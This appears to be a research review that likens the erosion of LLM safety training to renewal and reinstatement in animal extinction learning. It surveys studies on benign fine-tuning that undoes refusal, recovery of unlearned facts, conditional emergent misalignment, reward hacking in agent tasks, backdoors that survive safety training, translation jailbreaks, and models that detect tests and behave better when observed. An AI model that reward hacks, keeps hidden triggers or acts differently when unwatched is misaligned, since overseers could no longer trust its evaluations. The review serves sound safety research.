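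In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) varied more conditions and found a less alarming pattern. They trained four models on five benign datasets, with four combinations of training settings for each. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common. Only the smallest model, with one billion weights, became more harmful on average. The two models with eight billion weights ended about where they had started, and the model with four billion became safer. The final versions were usually the most accurate on the new task, so a company would be most likely to use them.

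Some of the apparent harm in that study was a measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions began to answer harmful requests with a single letter or word, and the automatic judge rated many of these useless answers unsafe. Researchers can also make the opposite error and mistake a loss of ability for safety. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), harmful compliance often fell to zero after five epochs, apparently because the models could no longer answer properly. Researchers can avoid both errors by scoring willingness and competence separately.

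Larger losses have occurred when researchers did the safety training themselves. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models one round of supervised safety training, then ordinary fine-tuning. When the safety training used a standard set of safe answers, the later fine-tuning raised a Mistral model's rate of harmful answers from 18% to 73% and a Qwen model's from 47% to 64%. Commercial chatbots go through more extensive safety training, so these figures may overstate the effect on them.

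A model may also go through several rounds of fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained a Mistral model and a Llama model on three tasks (writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions) in all six possible orders. Both models complied with more harmful requests afterwards than before, and the choice of last task explained much of the variation between orders.

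Benign fine-tuning can remove most of a model's safety training or almost none of it, depending on the model, the data, the length of training and the judge used to score the responses. This variation is useful for testing the extinction and forgetting theories, because they sometimes predict that different data will do the most damage.

### Which benign data weaken refusal most

The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that benign data will weaken refusal only when it corrects the model's answers. Fraser and colleagues tested something close to this by fine-tuning a model on questions from Alpaca and Dolly, with the original answers replaced by the model's own. Harmful compliance rose far less than it did with the original answers, and with the Dolly questions it fell after the first epoch. Most of the damage therefore depends on how far the new answers differ from the ones the model would have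 given, rather than on fine-tuning itself.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) similarly argues that individual examples pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour most strongly when its predictions are furthest from the answers in the data.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test in *Safety Offset Learning*. They trained three models to answer harmless requests that were initially refused. This substantially increased the models' compliance with harmful requests, whereas training on ordinary benign data caused comparatively modest safety losses. The Rescorla-Wagner account predicts this result for data that corrects many unnecessary refusals.

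Even after many corrected refusals, the model still largely refused harmful requests if it could link the corrections to some superficial feature of the training requests. With the same initial rate of refusal, harmful compliance was about ten times higher without such a feature than with one. The feature seems to act like the chamber in which extinction takes place. Much of the animal's new learning becomes tied to the chamber, which protects what it had learned about the tone.

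This result also explains how benign data can extinguish refusal even though it contains no harmful requests. If a model mistakes some harmless requests for harmful ones, fine-tuning does not reward it for refusing them, and the loss of refusal spreads to requests that really are harmful.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* also examines similarity, comparing models whose safety data resembled the later fine-tuning data to different degrees. Safety training held up less well when the resemblance was high, with harmful compliance up to 10.33% higher than when it was low. Extinction of refusal would explain this, since learning spreads most easily between similar cues. Forgetting would also explain it, since similar data probably relies on the same weights, and fine-tuning on it is therefore more likely to overwrite them.

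### Recovering unlearned facts

Experiments on refusal are ambiguous. When a model stops refusing and complies with a harmful request, an old tendency may have returned, or the model may have learned to follow instructions in general. Experiments that test facts avoid part of this problem. Nobody can work out from general principles whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, so a model that recovers the right year must have had some record of it.

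Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use this example to define removal. Let *θ* be the model's weights, *Y* the answer to a question and *U* an unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact only if the weights that it produces carry no information about the answer:

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

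Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger designed a practical test. They took facts that do not help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and made a Llama model with eight billion weights unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. If unlearning had deleted the facts, relearning some of them should not have brought back the rest. The researchers tried three unlearning methods and calculated a recovery rate:

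recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. Retraining still brought back much of the unlearned knowledge even when the unlearning was strong enough to cut the model's accuracy to 25% on material it was supposed to keep.

The recovery rate counts correct guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived. Suppose the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. A recovery rate of 88% then means that the unlearned model scores 70.4%. Above the level of guessing, it has recovered 45.4 of 55 points, or about 83%, which is still most of the original model's knowledge.

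The result was different for facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented names and years of birth, taught them to the model and then made it unlearn them. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. They gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned these facts, and its accuracy reached at most 31.2%. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, these two methods had removed almost all of the recoverable information. With the third method, the recovery rate was still high.

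A low recovery rate could also mean that the test cannot find well-hidden facts. To check, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts survived. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained it to hide some of those birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden facts, although it might miss facts hidden in many separate ways.

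Other researchers have found that models can recover unlearned facts without being retrained on any of them. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, report that training on unrelated data can restore performance almost completely. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also describes recovery after benign training and identifies syntax as the "hidden driver" of such failures. If so, sentences with the right structure could restore a fact even if they are unrelated to its subject.

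In Deeb and Roger's experiment, facts learned in pretraining mostly survived, while two of the three methods removed most of the facts learned in a short fine-tuning. This difference matters for the comparison with relapse because rats that pressed a lever for food also showed stronger renewal when they had more training before extinction. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. However, they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, and a fact is different from a tendency to help with harmful requests.

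### Drift back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a general reason why further training should erode alignment faster than pretraining. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, so they treat training as compressing several datasets with a limited number of weights. When the model is then trained on a small amount of new data, it loses its fit to the smaller of the old datasets faster. The rates of loss are roughly inversely proportional to the sizes of the datasets, so if the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would deteriorate roughly 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, in which the larger dataset is the stiffer spring and stretches less under the same pull.

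The theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together, so it does not account for the order of training. This limits its use in a dispute about forgetting, which depends largely on that order.

Their first experiment tested "resistance", the idea that a model moves back towards its pretrained state more easily than away from it. They divided a fine-tuning dataset into three parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later copies, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. The second direction, back towards the pretrained state, gave a lower error in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. The gap ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to substantial (0.2268 against 0.3229). But a lower error could also mean that the earlier copies gave more predictable answers, which would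 be easier for any model to learn.

In the second experiment, which tested "rebound", Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training were safer at first, but their safety declined faster during the unsafe training and they ended up less safe. The same pattern appeared when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

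If this holds generally, more safety training of the same kind would make relapse worse. Plain forgetting gives no obvious reason to expect that, and the animal evidence suggests the opposite, since relearning can be slow after very long extinction. The later slowing of the decline is less informative. Ji and colleagues attribute it to the model approaching its pretrained state, but most learning curves flatten as they near a limit.

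Unsafe examples also teach unsafe behaviour directly, so the rebound experiment cannot show whether an old behaviour returned or the model learned a new one. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* accepts and builds on Ji and colleagues' account. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with that account. After benign fine-tuning, their models with eight billion weights ended about as safe as they began, and only the smallest became less safe on average. Because they used benign data and different models and settings, their results do not refute the claim that rebound grows with size, but they do suggest that it may not extend to ordinary fine-tuning.

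### Relapse or plain forgetting

Many machine-learning researchers see the loss of safety as forgetting. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), for example, describes it as "a form of catastrophic forgetting in alignment". On this view, new training overwrites what the model learned most recently, which is its safety training.

The effects of training order fit this view. Besides their own results, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite an experiment by Ung and colleagues in which models had one round of safety training and one of task training, and lost more safety when the task training came second. However, latent-cause models of extinction also predict that an old behaviour will return as the safety data becomes less recent, so order effects alone can't show whether the cause is forgetting or relapse.

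Zhang and colleagues offer a more specific version of the forgetting account. Refusals tend to be short and similar. In their sample, half of the answers that one Llama model gave to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". When the researchers trained a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or an unrelated fixed sentence, it learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps. They argue that a stock refusal has little connection with the rest of what a model has learned, so later training can easily overwrite it.

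Safe answers that explain what is wrong with each particular request lasted somewhat better than the datasets' standard answers. In three pairings of a model with a safety dataset, they left the final rate of harmful answers 3 to 8 percentage points lower. But the Mistral model's rate still rose from 11% to 70%, so the stock wording of refusals accounts for only a small part of the loss in these experiments.

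The main results also differ in how well they match the forms of return in animals:

| Result | Closest form of return | Where the match fails | Comparison with a model that never learned the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on some old associations restores others (Hinton and Plaut) | Reinstatement | The first loss came from interference, not extinction | None, but guessing cannot explain the recovery because the associations were random |
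| Forgotten articles recover during a repeated cycle (Yang and colleagues) | Spontaneous recovery | It needs further training in a fixed order | None |
| Harmful compliance rises after benign fine-tuning (Fraser and colleagues) | Reinstatement or resurgence | The data rewards compliance with other requests | None |
| Retraining on some unlearned facts restores others (Deeb and Roger) | Reinstatement | Unlearning trains against the facts directly | Yes for invented birthdays, no for facts from pretraining |
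| A few unsafe examples quickly undo safety training (Ji and colleagues) | Rapid reacquisition | The experiment does not compare relearning with first learning | None |

Deeb and Roger's procedure resembles an experiment in which a rat loses its fear of both a tone and a light, and then receives shocks with the light alone. If the rat becomes afraid of the tone again, the shocks have reinstated that fear without being paired with the tone. Ordinary benign fine-tuning is harder to classify, because it counts as reinstatement only if the reward for answering a harmless request can serve as the "outcome" that once followed harmful compliance.

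None of these experiments is a clean test of resurgence. Such a test would require the model to refuse without being rewarded, while compliance also goes unrewarded. Most benign data gives the model little occasion to refuse. Wang and colleagues used requests that the model refused, but they also trained it to answer them.

To distinguish relapse from forgetting, researchers need a control model that never learned the behaviour but goes through the same later training. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) shows why. Researchers made image networks forget one of ten classes, then used a relearning procedure that raised average accuracy on that class to 32% for one forgetting method and 23% for another. Networks that had never trained on the class reached 33% after the same procedure, so the apparent recovery did not require any memory of the class.

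For harmful compliance, the equivalent experiment would start with two models, one pretrained on ordinary text and the other on the same text without the harmful material. Both would receive safety training until they refused harmful requests equally often, and then the same benign fine-tuning. If compliance then rose at the same rate in both, the loss of refusal would be enough to explain the result. If it rose sooner in the first model, some of that model's earlier tendency to comply must have survived. If both complied equally often but the first gave more useful answers, that would show only that its knowledge had survived.

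Pretraining a large model twice is expensive, so researchers may prefer to fine-tune an artificial bad behaviour into an existing model and then suppress it. The original model can serve as the control. But Deeb and Roger's results suggest that training can remove what a model learned in fine-tuning more easily than what it learned in pretraining, so a behaviour from pretraining might return even if the artificial one did not.

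## Tests that change the context and leave the model unchanged

Further fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the new training may have taught any bad behaviour that appears afterwards. A test of renewal avoids this problem by keeping the weights fixed and changing only the prompt or the setting. Any difference in behaviour then has to come from what the model had already learned.

Rats that learn a fear in one chamber and have it extinguished in a second regain it when they return to the first (ABA) and, more briefly, when they enter a third (ABC). Rats that learn and lose the fear in the same chamber sometimes regain it in a new one (AAB). If models are like rats in this respect, a suppressed behaviour should return to some extent in any context that differs from the one where training suppressed it. If it returns only in contexts similar to the one where the model learned it, there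 may be a simpler explanation than renewal.

### Emergent misalignment and mixed data

Most of these experiments use model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a fault in order to study it. The usual fault is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security holes and not mention them. The model also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that context already affected this early model, whose share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked coding.

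Dubiński and colleagues examined three ways of reducing emergent misalignment. All three worked on the standard test, in which a model answers eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and another model grades the answers. But bad answers came back when the questions contained cues from the training data. The researchers call this conditional misalignment.

The first remedy is to mix the bad data with good data. In one experiment, the training set consisted of 6,000 recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes and included something poisonous, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The researchers asked each test question in an ordinary version and a maritime one. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers about making a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. The rate was also zero for a user who was bored on a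 road trip, but 8.7% for one bored on a fishing trip. GPT-4.1 separated the two contexts less cleanly, giving some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

The effect was larger when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Their cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the cue and 22.3% of the time with it. For GPT-4.1, the rates were below 2.1% and 31.2%. Even at 90% insecure code, GPT-4o stayed below 0.4% on the standard test, so a developer who ran only that test would have seen almost nothing wrong. Other reminders of code also triggered misaligned answers, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, though its effect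 was more moderate.

These tests return to the context of the bad examples, as in ABA, but the training was what psychologists call discrimination training, not extinction. The model saw good and bad examples during the same period, so it could learn from the beginning to associate code with bad answers and chat with good ones. It never had a bad habit in ordinary conversation for later training to remove. A rat that receives shocks in one chamber and never in another would learn the same kind of distinction.

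### Benign training afterwards

The second remedy follows the ABA order properly. Dubiński and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code (A), then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful conversations (B), and tested it with and without the coding prompt. After 10,000 conversations, misaligned answers were close to zero without the coding prompt. With it, they were about ten times as common, but still only 0.41% of answers, and they came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

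This difference is in the direction that renewal predicts, and the researchers found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a second set of benign data. But the difference is very small compared with the 25.0% misaligned answers that GPT-4o gave under the same coding prompt after training on a mix with 90% insecure code. Benign training therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the bad behaviour, even in the context where the model learned it. Forgetting would explain this better than extinction, because overwriting old learning should remove the behaviour in every context, while extinction should leave much more of it for the old context to bring back.

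### Prompts that reframe the behaviour

The third remedy leaves the bad answers in the training data but changes the prompts so that the answers seem acceptable. In one version, the user asks for insecure code to show to a class. GPT-4.1 trained on such requests did well on the standard test, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same wording, so the wording alone did not cause the misalignment. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

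Inoculation prompting places a fixed instruction before every bad example in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues applied it to a dataset that teaches GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler would. When trained without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers when the instruction was absent at test time. When it was present, the successfully inoculated models did so close to 100% of the time.

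Other prompts also brought the persona back, among them "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". But there are reasons to doubt that any new context would do so. After identical training runs, "be funny" produced the persona 0% of the time in some models and 90% in others. The same prompt also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models that had never been inoculated, so part of its effect was unrelated to suppression. When the researchers inoculated with a different instruction, only that instruction and close paraphrases restored the persona.

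During inoculation, the model never loses the behaviour. It learns the behaviour under one prompt and then does not show it without that prompt, so none of the three labels really applies. The results look more like a generalisation gradient, in which a response weakens as the test moves away from the training cue. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this reading. Prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when the model's internal activity was closer to its activity under the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted how much a prompt would bring back better than the similarity between the prompts' texts did.

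### Agent tasks after chat training

The most realistic evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. The models learned to reward hack in coding tasks, which means they earned rewards by exploiting flaws in the scoring, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. They also became misaligned more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary of the study, safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks instead of just answering.

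The design is ABA if all agent tasks count as the context in which the models learned to cheat. But some of the tests differed from the coding tasks, and ABC may be the better label for those. The 70% figure is a maximum, so other tests showed less. This is still better evidence than the mixed-data experiments, because the safety training came after the bad behaviour and the researchers compared each test result with the earlier result on the same test.

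That comparison matters because chat and agent tests can give different results before any safety training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the first part of the study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most of the models learned to cheat, but broad misalignment was inconsistent. In one set of runs, the models learned about the cheats from invented documents, such as fake news articles and blog posts. Those that then cheated gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions 2.1% to 3.5% of the time. In a scenario called "Frame Colleague", the rate was between 15% and 65%. The models had received no chat-style safety training after learning to cheat, so such training cannot have caused this gap. If a model behaves well in chat and badly as an agent after safety training,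 the difference may have existed before that training.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models backdoors and then tried to remove them. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the malicious behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to make it misbehave.

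Later work found that backdoors planted during pretraining also persist. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that one trigger in a model with four billion weights still worked on about 92% of test prompts after several stages of clean training, two of which used safety data. They counted the trigger as working on a prompt if any of 32 attempts produced the behaviour. Backdoors were also more effective in larger models, which is a reason not to expect scale alone to solve the problem.

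A backdoor test looks like ABA, with the trigger as Context A, but training on clean data cannot extinguish the response to the trigger because the trigger never appears in that data. The nearest animal experiment would be to extinguish a rat's fear of a light and then find that it still fears a tone. Backdoors show that safety training can miss a behaviour that never appears during training, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens to a behaviour that does appear and is suppressed.

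### Changes of language and role

Translating a request may be a case of AAB renewal. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Yong and colleagues in which translating unsafe requests into languages with little training data got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. If GPT-4 learned both to comply and to refuse mainly in English, compliance carried over to the other languages better than refusal did. In rats, fear likewise carries over to new contexts better than extinction does. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows the mix of languages used in each kind of training. The model may also have failed to recognise some of the translated requests as harmful.

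Fukui's own experiments are a less direct comparison. A language model played groups of ten people living in a shared residence under increasing coercion. Some of these simulated people received a system prompt telling them to refuse harmful acts and protect the vulnerable. Having more such members lowered an index of group dysfunction by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. The instructions helped in eight of 16 languages and had no effect or did harm in the rest. The benefit in English appeared in all three model families that Fukui tested, but the reversal in Japanese depended on the model.

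The safety measure was a passage in the prompt, not training, so there was no suppressed behaviour to renew. Fukui also calculated the index from keyword lists for sexual content, protective speech and private thoughts, and these lists can miss indirect wording. The description of the method is inconsistent about whether the safety instructions were always in English or translated for each language. If they were always in English, the Japanese groups had to combine two languages, unlike the English groups. The experiments show that a safety instruction tested in English may fail in other languages, but they provide little evidence about extinction.

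The role that a prompt gives a model can also change its behaviour. Among Dubiński and colleagues' inoculated models, even telling them to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant significantly increased misaligned answers. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, instead varied the role during training. They rewarded 11 models for pleasing users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful choices. When the prompt described a general chatbot, larger models learned to exploit these users more than smaller ones did, but this link with size disappeared when the prompt described a therapist. Because the weights were changing throughout, this shows that role affects what a model learns, not that a change of role brings back behaviour the model had lost.

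### Old contexts and new ones

Except for the translated requests, the bad behaviour in these experiments returns most clearly in or near the context where the model learned it. Testing whether any new context would bring it back requires a cue that belongs to neither the bad training nor the safety training. Mai and Kaczér (2026) included one in *ContextLift*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice, inserting one harmless general request with a good answer after every five examples.

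They then put a sentence about the user's situation before the test questions. In the domain version, for instance, the user was changing passwords and turning on two-factor authentication. In the everyday version, the user was reorganising recipe cards and labelling spice jars. Neither sentence asked for anything. The percentages of misaligned answers were:

| Bad advice in training | No safety data, no cue | No safety data, domain cue | Safety data, no cue | Safety data, everyday cue | Safety data, domain cue |
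|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 36.0 | 63.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 18.9 |
| Legal | 37.7 | 69.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 41.9 |
| Medical | 34.4 | 75.3 | 5.6 | 11.7 | 58.2 |

The safety data removed 84% to 95% of the misaligned answers when there was no cue, but only 23% to 70% when there was a domain cue. The true reduction with the cue may be even smaller, because Mai and Kaczér counted only coherent answers, which inflated the rate for the model without safety data. Some prompts with domain cues could also be read as requests for advice on the subject. Leaving these out lowered the rates only slightly, to 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4%.

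The everyday cue is the closest test to ABC renewal in this literature, and it had little effect. For security and legal advice, misaligned answers were no more common with the cue than without it. For medical advice they were about twice as common, which might be a weak form of renewal. Comparing results with and without the cue is imperfect because the tests without one also included specially formatted versions of the questions. But the everyday and domain cues were tested on the same questions, and the domain cue produced 5 to 25 times as many misaligned answers as the everyday cue. In Charles and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the rats showed renewal on the first trial, in the third chamber as well as the original one. A new context therefore clearly affected the rats but mostly did not affect this model, although the rat result is a count of animals and the model result is a rate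 of answers.

Mai and Kaczér attribute this to a spurious correlation that the model learned. Every mention of security in the training data came with a bad answer, and none of the safety examples mentioned security, so the topic became a reliable cue for a bad answer, whatever the user asked. Charles and colleagues used a new sound to rule out the equivalent possibility in rats, that they feared the chamber itself. The model fails the same kind of check. A mention of passwords was enough to produce a bad answer to a question about making a quick buck, although that question had never been part of the bad training.

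The Rescorla-Wagner rule can fit this result if the topic, rather than the request, acquires most of the strength. Suppose bad training leaves the topic at 0.9 and requests in general at 0.1. Safety training in a plain chat format would reduce requests to 0.05 if the format is equally salient. The tendency to give a bad answer would be 0.05 in a new context and 0.95 whenever the topic came up. But these numbers are chosen to match the result. They also describe a topic that keeps nearly all its strength because safety training never included it, which is different from a suppressed response returning.

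Another condition in the same study supports the explanation. Mai and Kaczér attached sentences from the bad training data to half of the safety examples, and the domain cue then produced only 2.6% to 12.8% misaligned answers. This condition comes close to AAB, because the model was trained on both bad and good answers in the same context. If AAB renewal occurred, the everyday cue should have brought bad answers back, but it produced at most 1.6% misaligned answers. The other half of the safety examples had no such sentence, though, so part of the suppression took place outside that context.

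It is uncertain how far these results apply to other models. The poisonous recipes had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-7B, which gave 5.4% misaligned answers without a cue and 17.8% with a maritime one. But mixtures with insecure code, which had a large effect on GPT-4o, produced at most 2.5% misaligned answers in Qwen, with or without the coding prompt. The misaligned behaviour in all these tests also came from short fine-tuning on a narrow subject. A tendency to comply that a model learned from the whole range of pretraining text would have no single original context for a test to restore, so its return might depend more on how much the test differs from the safety training.

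### The test as a context

If safe behaviour depends on context, testing is a particularly important context, because many models can tell when they are being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from a policy institute, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge one model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

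A model can recognise a test without acting any differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats recognition and its effect on behaviour as separate questions. The best evidence that recognition affects behaviour comes from experiments that add or remove that recognition. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increases covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduces it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) also notes that misbehaviour reliably increased when Apollo and OpenAI removed this awareness.

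Renewal would explain these results if safety training mostly uses requests that look like test items. The test would then be the extinction context, where a rat appears calm even if its fear is intact. Ordinary use would be a new context, so users would see less safe behaviour than developers do. The model would not need to understand that it was being tested, just as a rat does not need to understand the experiment.

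But a model could also behave well in tests because it has learned what graders reward. Hobbhahn describes models that search for the grading program during a task and reason about what it will reward. Good behaviour would then be a response to being watched, and bad behaviour elsewhere would not require an old habit to return. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving all of a model's safety training examples an arbitrary feature, such as an unusual page layout, that is unrelated to whether anyone is watching. If the model later behaves worse whenever the layout is missing, even in an obvious test, its behaviour depends on the context of its safety training, as renewal predicts. If it behaves worse only when it has reason to think nobody is checking, renewal is the wrong explanation.

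## What remains inside a network after suppression

A model that refuses every harmful request in a test may have lost the tendency to comply, or it may still have a tendency that the test did not trigger. Researchers who study animals face the same problem. They infer what remains by observing the effects of drugs, delays and new chambers, but researchers who study neural networks can read every intermediate result of the network's calculations and change any of them to see what happens.

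### Reading and changing a network's internal state

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them in a series of layers. For each token, a layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list.

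A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses only a direction in the activations. The logit lens applies the network's final step to an earlier layer's activations to show which tokens would be most likely if the network stopped there.

Both methods can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes too. They can remove a direction from the activations (ablation) or copy in activations from another model (activation patching).

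Curvature measures how sensitive a behaviour is to changes in the weights. If the weights of a well-trained model move a small distance *α* in a direction with curvature *λ*, the error on that behaviour rises by about ½*λα*². For a step of a given size, the increase in error is therefore roughly proportional to the curvature.

### A network small enough to trace

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied suppression in a network whose features they could follow individually. Its input lists the strengths of 16 features, most of which are usually absent. An encoder compresses the list into four numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the 16 features from them. Because the features share four numbers, they overlap. In the main experiment, two features, A and B, lay in opposite directions on the same axis.

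The researchers trained the decoder to stop reporting B while keeping the encoder fixed. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random input with B gets a higher score than a random input without it. After suppression, AUROC averaged 0.505 over 100 networks, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers then restored one number, the bias that the decoder adds to B's score, to its earlier value, and the average rose to 0.815. However, at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored networks detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

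A bias can hide a signal because the output layer turns every negative score into zero. Suppose B's score is 0.6 times the strength of B, minus 0.6 times the strength of A, plus the bias. With a bias of −0.7 and strengths of at most 1, the score is always negative, so the output is zero. With a bias of −0.1, a B of strength 0.5 produces an output of 0.2, while an A of the same strength still produces zero.

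An output that becomes active again has not necessarily recovered. The researchers also tried dropping the minus sign from negative scores. In the example with a bias of −0.7, a B of strength 0.5 would then produce 0.4, but an A of the same strength would produce 1.0. In the real networks, B's output rose, but inputs without B usually scored higher than inputs with it (AUROC 0.159).

These networks kept their information about B because the encoder could not change. When the researchers let the encoder learn as fast as the decoder, most of the recoverable signal disappeared. The table gives average AUROC for 30 networks in each condition:

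| Test for B after suppression | Encoder fixed | Encoder trained too |
|---|---|---|
| Output with the bias restored | 0.820 | 0.501 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| Flexible probe made of decision trees | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| The same flexible probe with noise added to the activations | 0.915 | 0.502 |

When the output is silent, the signal inside the network may therefore be almost intact or nearly gone, so the output alone cannot establish whether the signal was suppressed or erased. Even where the linear probe found almost no information, the flexible probe found some, though a little noise was enough to hide it.

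B's signal can fade without a penalty on B. Samanta and colleagues took networks that had already stopped reporting B and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's contribution to the compressed code shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated this training with B absent from every input, the contribution stayed at 0.2. Training had reduced B's contribution because B interfered with the other outputs. The researchers do not claim that language models follow the same rules, but if large models do, a hidden behaviour should fade when it interferes with later training and last when later training never activates it.

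### Refusal after benign fine-tuning

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for hidden signals in two open models, a Llama with eight billion weights and a Qwen with seven billion. They used each model as released and after additional safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. The versions with additional training gave no harmful answers on the test benchmark. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca.

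Harmful compliance rose to between 59.6% and 85.7%, with the highest rate in the Llama model that had seen 256 safety examples. Compliance still exceeded 52% when the researchers picked the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, so a few unusual examples don't explain the rise. Rates were much lower, between 0.1% and 24.5%, when the researchers used the same number of examples but trained only a small set of added weights, a common method called LoRA that takes less compute.

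The damage sometimes extended beyond safety. In the Llama model with the highest compliance, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 52.5%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost about a third of its score above chance. The corresponding Qwen model's accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 70.9%, so it is the better example of a selective loss of safety.

The researchers used the logit lens and found that fine-tuning had not erased the refusal signal in the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples. Tokens that begin a refusal still became more likely through the middle and late layers, but tokens that begin a compliant answer now rose earlier and higher, so the refusal tokens never overtook them.

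Activation patching also pointed to the late layers. Guo and colleagues copied activations from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model, at the point where it produces its first token. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal, but a high figure is expected there because very little calculation remains after that layer. The weaker effect of copies at earlier layers is more informative. When given activations from a model that refused, the later layers of the fine-tuned model still tended to produce compliance.

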